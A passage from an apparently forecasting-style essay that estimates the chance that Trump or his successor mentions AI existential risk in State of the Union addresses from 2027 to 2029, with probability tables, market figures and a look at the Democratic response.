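Trump's relations with Democrats are a better reason for silence. In September he said that they were promoting fears about AI. If he wants deals with them in 2027, he has less reason to accuse them of a hoax in their own chamber. *Trump and Jeffries have 'positive' first phone call after midterm elections* (Parks, 2026) reports that the call focused on health care and immigration. There is also a precedent in climate change, which Trump ridiculed at Davos in 2020 and then left out of his address.

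### Estimates for each kind of mention

A dismissive mention in 2027 requires three things. Trump has to give the speech, which is about 95% likely. He then has to respond to people who fear AI, not just praise it, which seems about 60% likely, given that he responded to worries about electricity bills in 2026. He also has to say clearly enough what they fear. He did so in nearly all his September attacks, but the script and the audience make it less likely in this speech, so 45% is a fair guess. Multiplying the three gives about 26%.

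The chance of an endorsing mention in 2027 is about 5%. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave Trump a 23% chance of naming AI as an existential threat in any setting before 2026. He apparently never did, and he has since publicly committed to the opposite view. An endorsing mention would most likely be a boast that AI could have destroyed humanity but that his Accord, or an agreement with China, will prevent it. A serious accident before the speech would also raise the chance.

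The table extends these guesses to the two speeches that follow. The later figures assume that there has been no mention before them.

| Speech | Dismissive mention | Endorsing mention | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 address, Trump | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 2028 address, Trump | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| 2029 first-year joint address, new president | 5% | 25% | 30% |

The chance of a dismissal falls in 2028 because silence in 2027 would suggest that Trump had dropped the subject, while the chance of an endorsement rises because events will have had another year to change his mind. All these figures are judgements, and a reasonable person could halve or double the smaller ones.

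Combining them shows how much depends on the rules discussed at the start.

| What counts | Trump's two addresses | With the 2029 joint address |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention, including dismissals | 48% | 63% |
| Endorsing mentions only | 15% | 36% |

The old Metaculus figure of 40% lies between the extremes. Raising it after September 2026 because Trump had started talking about extinction would be right only if Metaculus counts mentions that dismiss the risk. If it doesn't, his hostility is a reason to lower the figure.

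Better evidence should arrive shortly before the speech. On the morning of the 2026 address, the press secretary named one phrase, "Midnight Hammer", and Trump used it. Such hints can mislead, though. Traders pushed the "Transgender" contract up to 94 cents after a news site reported that a young woman with a story on the subject would be a guest, but the contract failed. Ricci advised people to read Trump's latest posts, and said that excerpts usually come out in the early evening, while the full text stays private until he starts speaking. Several new posts about robots in the week before the 2027 address would justify a much higher probability of a dismissal.

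### The opposition response

The opposing party has responded to the address since 1966, and Democrats will do so in 2027. If their response endorsed the fear of AI existential risk, it would show that the party's leadership had adopted it, but it wouldn't count as a mention by the president.

There is perhaps a 15% chance that the official response mentions existential risk from AI. Democrats lead the calls for AI rules, but they choose speakers who can appeal to people outside the party, and those speakers have lately focused on the cost of living. Senator Elissa Slotkin included AI in a list of threats in 2025, and Governor Abigail Spanberger did not mention it in 2026. The safest AI subject for Democrats is regulation. A University of Maryland study cited by ITPro found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI. A speaker can call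 for that by talking about children, jobs or electricity, without mentioning existential risk.

Unofficial responses are less predictable. If Bernie Sanders answers Trump in 2027, he will almost certainly repeat his December warning to the Senate that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

### The president who takes office in 2029

A new president won't have to defend Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax. A Democrat would be more likely than a Republican to say the risk is real, because Democrats in Congress have spoken about it more and Democratic voters would expect a break with Trump. A Republican is harder to predict. JD Vance, for example, has read a detailed scenario in which AI destroys humanity and has admitted that he didn't know whether the government could call a pause.

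Events will probably matter more than party. Daniel Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance that the leading AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. If that happens, the new president will find the subject very hard to avoid in the 2029 address. If it doesn't, and the systems have stayed under control, a president could treat the warnings of 2026 as Bill Clinton treated the Year 2000 bug, as a problem that people had dealt with.

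The new president's first formal State of the Union comes in 2030, too late for Metaculus's 2030 deadline but in time for its 2040 one. The November 2025 forecasts put the chance of a mention at 40% before 2030 and 69% before 2040. If there is no mention before 2030, they imply about a 48% chance of one in the 2030s (0.29 divided by 0.60). Presidents will give eight or nine formal addresses in those years, so the implied chance for each is only 7 or 8%, oddly half the figure for 2026 to 2028.

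This makes some sense, since ten more years of silence would suggest a strong habit or a strict judge. But 7 or 8% a year looks too low, because at least two more presidents will give those speeches and any of them could decide to raise the subject.
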